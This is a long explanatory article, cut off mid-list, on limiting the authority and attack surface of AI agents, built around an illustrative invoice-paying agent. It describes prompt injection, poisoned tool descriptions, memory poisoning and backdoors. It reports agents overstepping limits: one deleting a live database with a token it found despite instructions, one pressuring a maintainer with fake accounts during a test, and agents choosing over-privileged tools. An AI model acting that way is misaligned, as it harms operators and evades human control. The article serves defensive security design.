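# Reducing attack surfaces and adding redundancy in AI systems with high-stakes authority

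## What high-stakes authority means for an AI system, and the security principles applied to it

Companies and public bodies connect language models to payment systems, server controls and approval queues, so a model's output can move money, reconfigure a network or approve another person's request. Such a system has high-stakes authority when one wrong action could do great harm or would be hard to undo. Engineers limit the danger by reducing the attack surface, which is the set of places where an outsider can reach the system, and by adding redundancy, which means extra components that can catch a mistake or take over after a failure. Most of the underlying ideas come from computer security and reliability engineering and are decades older than language models.

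Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent opens each emailed invoice, compares it with the purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. It pays 200 invoices a day averaging $2,000 each, for a total of $400,000 a day, or about $50,000 an hour over an eight-hour day. The figures are illustrative, and the case simplifies a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American partners, announced the guidance's release on 1 May 2026.

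In the agencies' version, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

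### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as a generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. A model that summarises an invoice in a chat window becomes an agent when software passes its output to the bank.

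Authority is the set of actions a system can cause, directly or by approving or triggering the actions of others. Indirect authority is easy to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, illustrated this with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access today, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an invoice agent that may pay only registered suppliers can in effect pay anyone if it may also edit the register.

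An agent's action is consequential if the harm it could cause would be large or hard to reverse. Overpaying a long-standing supplier by $2,000 is a nuisance, since the supplier will probably return the money. Changing that supplier's bank details moves no money, but it can send every later payment to a thief.

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can put something in or get something out. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* gives nearly the same definition and places those points on the system's boundary. For the invoice agent, they include the mailbox, every attached file, the accounting software and any web page the agent opens. They also include its outgoing email, through which it could leak one supplier's prices to another.

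The trusted computing base is the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* counts the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is justified. If only a line in an AI agent's instructions keeps it from paying an unknown account, the model is part of the trusted computing base. If the payment service rejects any account missing from a company's supplier register, the rule holds even when the model misbehaves, and the company relies on the service, the register and the machines they run on.

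Redundancy means having more than one component that can do or check the same thing, so that a single failure does not decide the outcome. For example, a small program that recomputes each total from the purchase order can catch an amount the model misread. Redundancy helps less when both components fail on the same input or from the same cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If two checks rely on the same forged purchase order, neither will detect the forgery.

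### Where the harm comes from

Harm can start with an outsider who manipulates the system, with an ordinary fault, or with the model's own unwanted conduct. A fraudster might use white text on a white background in an invoice to tell the agent that a supplier has changed banks. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to make an AI model follow their instructions by placing text in material it reads. Outsiders can also use a compromised tool, as in the agencies' scenario, or a backdoor that somebody planted in the model.

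An ordinary fault needs no enemy. The model reads $2,000.00 as $200,000, or the bank's confirmation arrives late and the agent pays twice.

A model can also pursue its task in a way its operators would have forbidden, even when nobody is attacking it and nothing is broken in the usual sense. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards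 off, so the episode is weak evidence about how often a normally deployed model would do the same.

The same defence often works against manipulation, model error and misaligned objectives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two security groups, argues that limits on an agent's actions should hold whichever of these causes a prohibited action. For example, a payment service that rejects unregistered accounts blocks a payment to one in all three cases. Testing does differ by cause, because a low rate of random errors is little evidence that a system will withstand an opponent who searches for the one input that gets through.

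### Principles from 1975, and one from reliability engineering

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles instead of a method. They regarded the principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, and a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. Six of the principles apply directly to agents.

Least privilege is the rule that a component holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It limits the damage from an accident or attack. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused the permission. The procurement agent breaks this rule, and so does another of the six agencies' hypothetical agents, which installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean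 up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Under least privilege, an invoice agent could read invoices and purchase orders and request payments to registered suppliers, but it could not edit the supplier register.

Permissions help only if something checks them. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. For an agent, it sits outside the model, compares every requested action with a policy, and cannot be bypassed. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier approval. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it cached at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components, so the attacker reaches account functions that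 should have required a fresh check on each request.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys for one action, as with bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the command. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that once different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what the keys protect. At the invoice company, the person who registers a supplier's bank details should not also be able to release the payment.

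Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that no rule permits, including in cases nobody has thought about. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the company keeps a list of accounts the agent may pay and leaves one out by mistake, a supplier complains within days. If it instead keeps a list of accounts the agent may not pay, an omission means the agent can pay an account it shouldn't, and perhaps nobody notices.

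Economy of mechanism, the principle of keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, is also meant to guard against silent errors. Ordinary use does not reveal a hole in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users do not try forbidden routes. Someone has to find the hole by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when the code is short.

Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. The procurement scenario begins with a failure of this principle, since the organisation gave its agent too many permissions because narrower ones were inconvenient.

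These principles mostly concern who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder list redundant circuits and programmed cross-checks among security techniques, but their paper concentrates on access control and authentication. For redundancy, engineers draw on the study of reliability. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) name four ways to make a system dependable: fault prevention, fault removal, fault forecasting and fault tolerance. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering correct service although some faults remain. In this field, a fault is distinct from the error it produces and the failure that may follow. A flaw in how the model reads scanned digits is a fault, the wrong amount in the payment queue is an error, and the overpayment is a failure. A fault-tolerant design catches the wrong amount before it is paid.

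### What is different about an AI model

In its notice, NIST asked developers, companies and researchers roughly how much of this carries over to agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that the fundamental principles remain relevant but need adaptation. The difficulties come from three properties of the models.

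The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can declare its permissions in advance, but people give an agent its task in ordinary language, and that task may change with every message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and software must infer the new ones from a sentence when untrusted text may already be in the model's working context. The invoice agent is an easier case because its job hardly varies, so a person can write most of its policy beforehand. This is a reason to prefer narrow agents wherever authority is high.

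A language model also receives its operator's instructions and the data it works on, such as the supplier's invoice, as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Conventional systems have ways to keep instructions and data apart. A processor can refuse to execute anything in memory reserved for data, and a database can treat what a user types purely as a value. The operator cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads, because agents learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and a genuine invoice contains a due date and an account number that the agent is supposed to act on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but current agents have trouble establishing the source.

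Finally, a model can respond to the same prompt with different actions, because of random sampling or small differences in context. This matters most when a model enforces the security rules. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that denies unauthorised requests 99% of the time, and point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 100 forged invoices past such a monitor has about a 63% chance of getting at least one paid. The researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic component, which is the main argument for keeping the model out of the trusted computing base.

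Even a monitor that assesses every individual request correctly can miss harm spread over several requests. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing authorisation software checks each request separately, but an agent can combine permitted steps into a result nobody authorised. For example, reading a confidential contract and emailing a supplier may each be acceptable, but emailing the supplier after reading the contract may not be.

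### Fewer parts or more checks

Reducing the attack surface can conflict with adding redundancy, because the first generally means removing components and the second means adding them. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface, but they also recommend overlapping layers of security controls, several independent monitoring systems, and redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. The 1975 list already contains this conflict, since economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and separation of privilege means requiring a second key.

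Both pieces of advice are sound, and which should prevail depends on how a new component connects to the rest of the system. Suppose the company adds a second model to review payments. The reviewer reads the same hostile invoices as the agent and needs its own access to the purchase orders, so an outsider gains new points of entry. If both models must approve a payment, an attacker who controls only the reviewer can delay payments but cannot make one. If either model can release a payment alone, the attacker has a second way to steal. In both arrangements, the reviewer adds code that somebody must maintain and inspect.

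The six agencies are cautious about using agents for high-stakes work at all. They state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. Yet they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler solution, or abolishing a low-value process, would serve better. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise putting resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk before efficiency. The agencies support this advice with hypothetical scenarios and give no failure rates, so it is best read as the shared judgement of experienced defenders.

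The position is somewhat inconsistent, since the same document sets out approval rules for high-stakes actions that an organisation following the advice would not delegate. The agencies presumably expect many organisations to delegate more than they recommend. An agent that sends out $50,000 an hour is hard to describe as low-risk, and the company's best chance of reducing the risk is to grant it as little authority as possible.

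## Deciding how much authority to give the system

An organisation can decide how much authority to give an agent in four steps. It first asks whether the task needs an AI model at all, then lists every action the system could cause, grades each action by the harm it could do, and chooses how independently the system may take it. Gaps in the list are especially serious because nobody will grade or limit the missing actions.

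### Whether the task needs an AI model

The six agencies' advice to consider a simpler solution is easiest to apply to one part of a job at a time. Paying an invoice involves reading the document, finding the purchase order, comparing the amounts and instructing the bank. Only the reading calls for a language model, because every supplier lays out its invoices differently. An ordinary program can compare two totals and will give the same answer every time.

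The company could therefore have the model only fill in a form with the supplier's name, the order number and the amount, and leave the rest to ordinary software. The model would then need no access to the bank. It could still cause a wrong payment by misreading an invoice, but only if the error passed the software's checks. If suppliers agreed to send invoices in a standard electronic format, the company might not need a model at all.

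Some invoices are hard to handle this way, for example when a supplier delivers half an order, adds a freight charge or bills two orders together. The company may want an agent that can interpret such cases and pay without waiting for a clerk, and the remaining steps assume that it does.

### Listing every action the system could cause

An agent's list of tools can leave out most of its authority, so the list is only a starting point. PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms, learned this when a coding agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

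The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old.

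Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and adds that Railway later recovered the data. He and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be restricted to a single project and environment, but conceded that this option was not obvious when creating one. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the restrictions Abdelwahab describes limit which projects a token can reach, but not which operations it can perform. A token created to manage one project's domains might therefore still have deleted that project's data.

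Crane also reports that the agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what led to the action, but both companies agree on what the token could do.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause on any resource, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. For the invoice agent, this includes whatever it could do with a password that somebody once emailed to the accounts mailbox, or with a login saved on the machine it runs on. Removing these leftover credentials before launch is an easy way to reduce the agent's authority.

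### Authority through approvals and other agents

Even a complete list of each agent's permissions can miss authority that arises between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access (the gatekeeping argument), and an agent's reach depends partly on the other agents it can influence (the composition argument). A review that examines one permission at a time may overlook both.

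Suppose the company adds an onboarding agent, which reads emailed application forms and enters new suppliers in the register. It cannot pay anyone, and the invoice agent cannot edit the register, so each set of permissions looks sensible on its own. But the onboarding agent in effect controls whom the invoice agent may pay, so a fraudster who gets it to register a fake supplier then only has to send the invoice agent an invoice.

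Parisel maps how agents can influence each other. Two agents count as meeting if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Messages count as influence in both directions, because the reply to a delegated task can carry hostile instructions back to the agent that delegated it. Two agents that meet are connected on the map only if their combined permissions reach far enough across the organisation.

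The analyst measures reach by how far apart two resources are in the organisation's hierarchy. For any two resources, the analyst finds the smallest unit containing both and counts its depth D, with the whole enterprise at depth 0. The distance is 2^−(2D+1), which is 1/2 if only the whole enterprise contains both, 1/8 if the smallest shared unit is one level down, and 1/32 if it is two levels down. The analyst multiplies this distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2 and compares the result with a threshold the organisation chooses.

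In Parisel's worked example, one agent puts evidence in a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release a resource to the first. The widest gap between what the requesting agent can write and what the deciding agent can read is from Finance to Engineering, which share a parent unit at depth 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. This equals the example's threshold, so the connection is added to the map, where the analyst can see that the requesting agent can influence its own approver.

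Parisel then counts each agent's authority as its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the connections. A design passes if no agent's authority spans too great a distance, policy explicitly permits every connection, and no harmful combination remains. Harmful combinations include an agent that influences its approver, an approver that influences the agent whose access it controls, and a chain that joins two areas the organisation wants to keep apart. The organisation must repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

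The arithmetic is less convincing than the two arguments behind it. If everything the onboarding and invoice agents touch lies within Finance, their distance is at most 1/32 times 2, or about 0.063. The example's threshold would leave them off the map, although together they can pay a thief. A lower threshold would include them but would also add many more connections to review. Parisel presents the map as a cautious screening tool and demonstrates it only on an invented organisation. A company with a handful of agents could get most of the benefit by asking of each one who acts on what it writes and whose access it controls.

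### Grading each action

The company then grades each action on the list by its impact, by whether anyone can reverse it, and by how fast the harm occurs. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) sort an agent's tools into three risk grades: low for tools that only read information, medium for tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data, and high for tools that transfer anything of value or have effects that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

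Two people independently graded each tool in Iyer and Babu's collection, and the tool received the higher grade when they disagreed. They disagreed, for example, about a tool for editing calendar events, which is harmless unless the event is a legal deadline. Choosing the higher grade makes sense because grading a tool too high only adds an authorisation step, while grading it too low can expose a dangerous action.

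This scheme gives a $20 payment and a $250,000 payment the same grade because both transfer value, so the company also has to consider the amount. The scheme also leaves out speed, which determines whether anyone has time to intervene. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that grading tools individually misses the danger of using them in sequence.

Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on how it is carried out. At the time PocketOS lost its database, volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. An organisation can likewise lower an action's grade by adding a delay. The invoice company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for two days, which would give the real supplier or a clerk time to object.

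The following grades for the invoice agent are illustrative, and the last column gives the degree of independence the company might choose.

| Action | Possible harm | Can the company reverse it? | Time until harm | Grade | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and its purchase order | Little by itself | Nothing to reverse | None | Low | Acts freely |
| Put an invoice on hold | A late payment | Yes | Days | Medium | Acts within limits |
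| Pay a registered supplier up to $20,000 | Loss of the payment | Sometimes | Seconds | High | Acts within limits |
| Pay a registered supplier more than $20,000 | A larger loss | Sometimes | Seconds | High | Proposes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Loss of all later payments until someone notices | The details, but rarely the money | Days or weeks | High | Advises |

### Choosing how independently the system acts

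A system that advises gives information to a person, who decides what to do and does it. A system that proposes actions prepares each one so that a person only has to approve it, which protects the company only if that person examines the proposal. A system that acts within limits proceeds without approval, while software outside the model restricts amounts, recipients or frequency. A system that acts freely can use all its permissions without asking, and people review the results afterwards, if at all.

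The company should make this choice separately for each action. A single setting for the whole agent would either require a clerk's approval each time the agent reads an invoice or let it change bank details without approval. The agent can act freely on actions with low grades, provided the review of combinations has not found a problem. If the company is unsure about an action, it can start by having the agent only propose it, then compare the proposals with what its clerks would have done before letting the agent act.

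An agent that only gives advice can still have authority. If a clerk routinely changes bank details whenever the agent reports that a supplier has moved banks, the agent controls those details in practice. Parisel's review queue has the same problem, except that an agent makes the decision there instead of a person. The clerk needs evidence that did not come through the agent, for example from calling the supplier at the phone number the company already has.

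### Calculating the worst-case loss

For actions that move money, the company can calculate what its limits are worth. Worst-case loss is the most that can be lost before someone stops the system:

worst-case loss = cap per payment × payments per minute × minutes until stopped

Suppose the bank accepts payments of up to $250,000, the agent can submit ten a minute, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop it. With these illustrative figures, the worst-case loss is $75 million, even though the agent normally pays out $400,000 a day. The formula leaves out how likely the loss is. It assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and uses every minute, which is the right assumption for finding out what the limits would prevent.

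Cutting the cap to $20,000 reduces the loss to $6 million. The lower cap is ten times the average invoice, so most payments should still go through without a clerk. The submission rate is also easy to cut, because the agent normally pays 25 invoices an hour and ten a minute is 24 times that. With the lower cap, a limit of one payment a minute would reduce the loss to $600,000.

A ceiling on the total works better than either. Suppose the payment service refuses any payment that would take the total for the previous 60 minutes above $200,000. The worst-case loss over 30 minutes is then $200,000, however the attacker splits up the payments. An attacker sending ten payments of $20,000 would reach the ceiling within the first minute, so the speed of the company's stopping mechanism hardly affects the loss in the first hour.

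The ceiling has to apply over a rolling hour. If the count restarted at the top of each hour, an attacker could take $200,000 at 9:59 and another $200,000 at 10:00. All the agents that can pay from the account also have to share one ceiling, because three agents with separate ceilings could lose three times as much.

A ceiling of $200,000 an hour is still four times normal demand, which leaves room for busy periods but also lets a thief take half a day's payments in an hour. It also doesn't limit the total loss. If nobody is watching from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent could lose more than $12 million. The company can limit this loss by adding a daily ceiling or blocking payments outside working hours.

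The calculation leaves out some harms, such as a change to a supplier's bank details or a leak of prices. For these, the company has to rely on limiting what the agent is permitted to do.

### Keeping permissions close to the task

Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent could choose among six tools that were each sufficient for the task, three with modest privileges and three with more than the task required. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. It can send the change through the personnel department's usual process, or skip the checks by writing directly to the employee database.

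The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the less powerful ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

By design, each modest tool in the test returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it. GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The overall rates therefore probably overstate how often agents turn to powerful tools when everything works, and several of the models have newer successors. However, temporary errors are common in real systems, and the PocketOS agent started looking for a token after running into one obstacle.

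Telling an agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried all the weaker ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. With both, the most successful model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but in the rest it still used one or failed to finish. Removing tools the agent doesn't need is safer than relying on labels and instructions.

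People often grant a system far more authority than its task needs, as the organisation in the agencies' procurement scenario did. Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and manage code. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use roughly 40 tools on any repository that is open to its user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. The excess access is dangerous because anyone can post an issue in a public repository. Researchers have reported an attack in which an instruction in such a repository led an agent to publish its user's private code.

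A read-only token for the one repository would have blocked that attack, but the assistant needs write permission if the user next asks it to fix a failing build. Temporary, task-scoped permissions address this by giving the assistant a new credential for each task. Software outside the model determines what the task needs and issues a short-lived credential for only those operations and resources. GitHub already lets apps obtain one-hour tokens limited to specific repositories and permissions.

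The invoice agent's credential could let it read one invoice and its purchase order, and request one payment to the supplier for no more than the order's value. The credential could expire after ten minutes. An instruction hidden in the invoice could not then make the agent pay someone else. A general assistant's tasks vary more, so it may discover halfway through a task that it needs access its credential doesn't grant.

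### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege for agents whose needs change in this way. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and may request more from a program outside the model, which issues short-lived credentials within limits the agent's owner has set in advance. The organisation's security staff also prohibit certain permissions and combinations entirely. For example, the Agents Rule of Two forbids combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world.

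Each extra permission is a temporary lease. In the paper's illustrative figures, read permission lasts up to 60 minutes and write permission up to 20. While the agent holds a lease, it draws on a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can save budget by returning a permission early. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all permissions above the baseline.

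The base price per minute depends on how powerful the permission is: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The issuer multiplies this by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already touched. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the Rule of Two's three elements is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Frequent requests also raise the price.

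Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and now has to fix the failing build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write brings in the second element and raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. If the assistant reads for six minutes, asks to write only once it has found the fault, and returns both permissions six minutes later, it uses 93 units, including 12 added for the repeated request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

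In a second simulated task, a malicious issue contains instructions for the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant requests private repositories one at a time, with each request using more of the budget than the last, and obtains eight before the remaining budget is too small for another. It keeps access to each for between 11 and 18 minutes, until the budget runs out. When it tries to publish, the ceiling blocks it because the session has combined untrusted input with private data. The block remains after the assistant loses access to the repositories, since the assistant may still have their contents in its working context. The ceiling prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the assistant can access and for how long.

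The budget does provide one firm limit. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the agent can spend at most 900 units in an hour unless its owner approves more. Even at the lowest possible price, that buys at most the equivalent of five write permissions held for the whole hour. But Parkinson and colleagues point out that this limits exposure and not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. A payment can also take seconds, so the invoice company would gain more from its payment ceiling than from the budget.

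The guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would bypass it. The proposal is untested, and the paper presents its simulation as an illustration rather than a result. The experiment with tool labels covered only showing an agent what its choices cost, without leases, a ceiling or an enforced budget.

### When authority grows after the assessment

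Organisations often extend a system's authority after they have assessed it, by raising a limit or connecting another tool. An example from conventional software is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control system that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down under certain conditions. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Boeing had presented MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as a modification of an existing system, and the FAA gave it little attention. Late in the certification process, Boeing greatly increased MCAS's power to push the nose down so that it would cover low-speed stalls as well as the high-speed ones Boeing had planned for, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The US transport department's Inspector General found that "Boeing did not submit certification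 documents to FAA detailing the change", as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not, as Courthouse News reported. These engineers and officials, whose approval depended on how powerful the system was, were therefore judging an earlier version of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, also blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight.

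The invoice company can guard against a smaller version of this by having its payment service reject any new limit until the person who approved the old one signs off on a new calculation of the worst-case loss. Suppose a manager wants to raise the cap from $20,000 to $50,000 to spare the clerks some work. The worst-case loss over 30 minutes would rise from $6 million to $15 million without the hourly ceiling but stay at $200,000 with it, which would make the request much easier to grant.

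## Finding and closing the paths from outside input to consequential actions

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the damage an attacker can do after gaining influence over it. A company can also make that influence harder to gain by finding every path by which an outsider's text could reach a consequential action, and closing the ones the business can do without. Security researchers first tried counting a system's openings, and the weaknesses of those counts help explain why tracing paths works better.

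### Measuring an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, compared versions of Windows by counting 20 kinds of feature that attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone can alter. Each instance adds a weight to the total, such as 1.0 for an open socket. An installed service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator privileges, so a service with both traits adds 2.1.

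The totals roughly matched what users had experienced. Applying a security checklist to Windows NT 4.0 with its web server cut the total from 598.3 to 395.4, and the Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down this way. Windows 2000 came with its web server switched on, and many people whose machines caught Code Red or a similar worm, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running one. A company can make the same mistake with an agent if it never checks which connections are on by default.

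Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, gave the weights a clearer basis. They count the methods through which data enter or leave a program, the channels that connect it to the outside, and the stored data items that outsiders can influence. Each item's weight is the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort needed to access it. For a method, they estimate damage from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights an attacker needs before using it. At the invoice company, the public mailbox would get a high weight because anyone can write to it and the agent that reads it can make payments. A supplier website that feeds the same agent would get a lower weight if it required a login.

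A smaller count does not prove that a system is safer. Howard and colleagues warn that their total combines different kinds of openings, so a system with many of one kind can score the same as a system with many of another. The total also applies to only one configuration, and it rises as the owner turns features back on. They advise against comparing Windows with Linux because the two face different threats.

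The number of open channels also doesn't show where each one leads. If a company closes nine of its ten channels, a fraudster can still steal through the tenth if it reaches the payment service. To attack a conventional program, someone usually needs both an open channel and a flaw in the code behind it, but a sentence in an invoice can redirect an agent built on a language model even when the agent's code works exactly as its programmers intended.

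### Where an outsider's text can enter

Documents, messages and web pages are the most obvious entry points. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot talk to the agent and can only plant material for it to find. It describes this attacker as the most constrained kind, but a highly realistic one. Agents that browse the web are especially exposed because, as Anthropic points out, every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry hostile instructions.

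An attacker can plant false data instead of instructions. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate method of attack, which includes supplying false values for sensitive financial settings. An invoice with an inflated total contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through.

Tools bring outside text to an agent through their outputs and their descriptions. Outputs can include an outsider's words, as when accounting software returns a note that a supplier typed. Anyone who can edit a tool's description can also influence the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent cannot tell this server from a legitimate one, and instructions hidden in the server's tool descriptions make the agent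 leak data.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also store an attack and act on it later. Chu warns that a document found during a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated task, with nothing visibly wrong either time. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers who could only send the agent ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests for attacks that develop across sessions, so low scores on today's injection tests are weak evidence about this danger.

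Other agents are an entry point too, since one that an outsider has compromised can pass hostile instructions to agents that trust it.

The supply chain includes the model itself, the software packages around it and the servers that provide its tools. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular phrase appears. Kim and colleagues consider attackers with access to an agent's internals the most dangerous but least practical. The phrase that activates a backdoor in the invoice agent could arrive in an ordinary invoice, so closing other channels also gives some protection against backdoors.

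These entry points multiply as an agent becomes more flexible. Kim and colleagues note that in a simple chatbot, the only route runs from the user's message to the model's reply. Memory, tools and web access each add routes, some of which connect to one another.

### Tracing the paths

To find the paths, a reviewer starts with the consequential actions the company identified when it decided how much authority to grant. For each action, the reviewer asks which component triggers it, what that component reads beforehand, and who can write to each of those sources. If another program writes to a source, the reviewer asks the same questions about that program. The reviewer follows each branch until it reaches something only trusted staff can change or something an outsider can influence, and counts the branch as a path if an outsider can influence its end.

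Working backwards from a consequential action helps uncover indirect routes. A supplier might type a note on a website, and an overnight program might copy it into the accounting records, where the agent reads it the next day. A reviewer who listed only the agent's direct contacts with outsiders would probably treat the accounting records as internal.

The reviewer should trace the system as it actually runs, including its stored credentials. No design document for PocketOS's coding agent would have shown a route to the live database, because the token that gave access to it was in an unrelated file.

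Suppose that the invoice agent, before the company restricts it, has five channels that can carry an outsider's text:

- invoices attached to emails
- the text of the emails themselves
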